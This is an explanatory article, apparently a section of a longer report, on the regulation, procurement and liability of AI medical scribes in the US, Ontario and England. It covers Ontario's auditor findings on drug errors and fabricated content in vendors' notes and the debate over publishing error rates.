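The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of software from the American definition of a medical device. Slides from the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates devices, list administrative support, electronic patient records and some decision support among them. An AI scribe that only drafts notes probably falls under one of the first two. If it also suggests a diagnosis or treatment, that function has to meet the conditions for decision support to be excluded as well.

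The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026) revised the agency's interpretation of those conditions. According to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, the software must not analyse medical images or certain signals. *A new era for clinical decision support software*, by the law firm Haynes Boone, lists the other conditions: the software must work with medical information, support a healthcare professional's decisions, and let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

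The last condition is hard for an opaque model to meet. If a scribe added "start apixaban" to a plan, a link to the transcript could show that the patient had an irregular heartbeat, but not why the model chose that drug. The software would need to give clinical reasons that a doctor could verify, such as the relevant guideline and the patient's risk of stroke.

American law appears looser than the MHRA's guidance here, because software that suggests a diagnosis can avoid being classed as a medical device if a professional can check the reasons for its suggestion. Neither approach requires the maker of a tool that only writes notes to show that the notes are accurate before selling it, as the maker of a medical device would have to.

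### Ontario's purchasing test

Buyers can demand evidence even if regulators do not, but Ontario's procurement agency, Supply Ontario, gave accuracy little weight when it approved 20 vendors from which doctors and clinics could buy AI scribes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that accuracy was worth 20 of 530 points, while a vendor's presence in the province was worth 159. The pass mark was 371, with no minimum for accuracy, so a vendor could score zero for accuracy and still be approved.

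Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals reviewed the notes. All 20 approved vendors' notes had problems:

- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Nine contained fabrications, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one recording.

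Two recordings are far too few to estimate an error rate. Even two perfect notes would have ruled out only error rates above 78%. Vendors also processed the recordings themselves. They signed a statement that the notes were unedited, but nothing stopped them from running a recording several times and submitting the best note.

Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future but refused to give accuracy and security more weight, arguing that its mandatory and technical criteria together were sufficient. It will consider live demonstrations and will study whether scribes can require doctors to confirm that they have reviewed each note. A confirmation button, like a signature, wouldn't show that the doctor had read the note carefully.

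The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, considers the inaccuracies manageable if buyers are disciplined and people review the notes. Those conditions are reasonable, but the audit found that the purchasing had not been disciplined. Ontario doctors who use scribes argue in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* that the audit's most significant finding was that the agency relied on information from vendors without independent verification. England's supplier registry has a similar weakness, because suppliers certify themselves and NHS England makes only preliminary checks that their submissions are complete.

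### Who answers for a signed note

According to the July letter from NHS England and the MHRA, a clinician in England who uses a scribe is responsible for reviewing and approving its text before anyone relies on it for care. The organisation is responsible for deploying the product safely. A doctor who signs a note with an invented allergy is therefore responsible for having approved it, but the hospital must still do more than tell doctors to read carefully.

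Financial liability is less certain. NHS England describes it as "complex and largely uncharted", with little case law. A hospital or GP practice owes its patients a duty of care that it can't pass on to a supplier, so it may have to pay a claim even if the software caused the error. It could then try to recover the money from the supplier. NHS England advises organisations to set out each side's liability in the contract, including what happens if the hospital has written its own templates.

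Such a dispute is easier to settle if the hospital has kept the recording, the original draft and the signed note. Without the recording and the draft, the signature may be the only evidence of who was responsible.

If the scribe is a medical device, the law also requires its maker to monitor it after release and report serious incidents to the MHRA. For other scribes, hospitals depend much more on their contracts and local incident reports.

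### Whether makers should publish error rates

The main argument for publication is that buyers need the information and makers can most easily provide it. A maker could test thousands of notes once, while each small clinic would struggle to check 299 notes. NHS England already tells buyers to ask for error rates, so suppliers should have them. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro suggest that makers have little commercial reason to publish safety data unless regulators demand it.

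The argument against this is that a published error rate could mislead, because the counting method alone can more than triple it. If makers had to publish a single number, those that searched hardest for errors would look worst, and others could improve their figures by counting leniently. The number would also go out of date with the next model. If techUK is right that most scribes are low-risk administrative tools, compulsory safety testing might also burden small companies without much benefit to patients.

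These are good objections to publishing a percentage alone, but weaker objections to publishing it with the software version, the date, the test cases, the reviewers' instructions and an estimate of how many errors the reviewers missed. Fox and colleagues released their prompts, model versions and findings, but none of the vendor evaluations they cite published its counting method.

It would be better still if an independent body tested every scribe on the same private recordings, and again after each major update. Buyers could then compare them without relying on the makers' error counts. Each hospital would still have to check a sample of its own notes, because no national test can reproduce its patients' accents, its specialties and the microphones in its consulting rooms.
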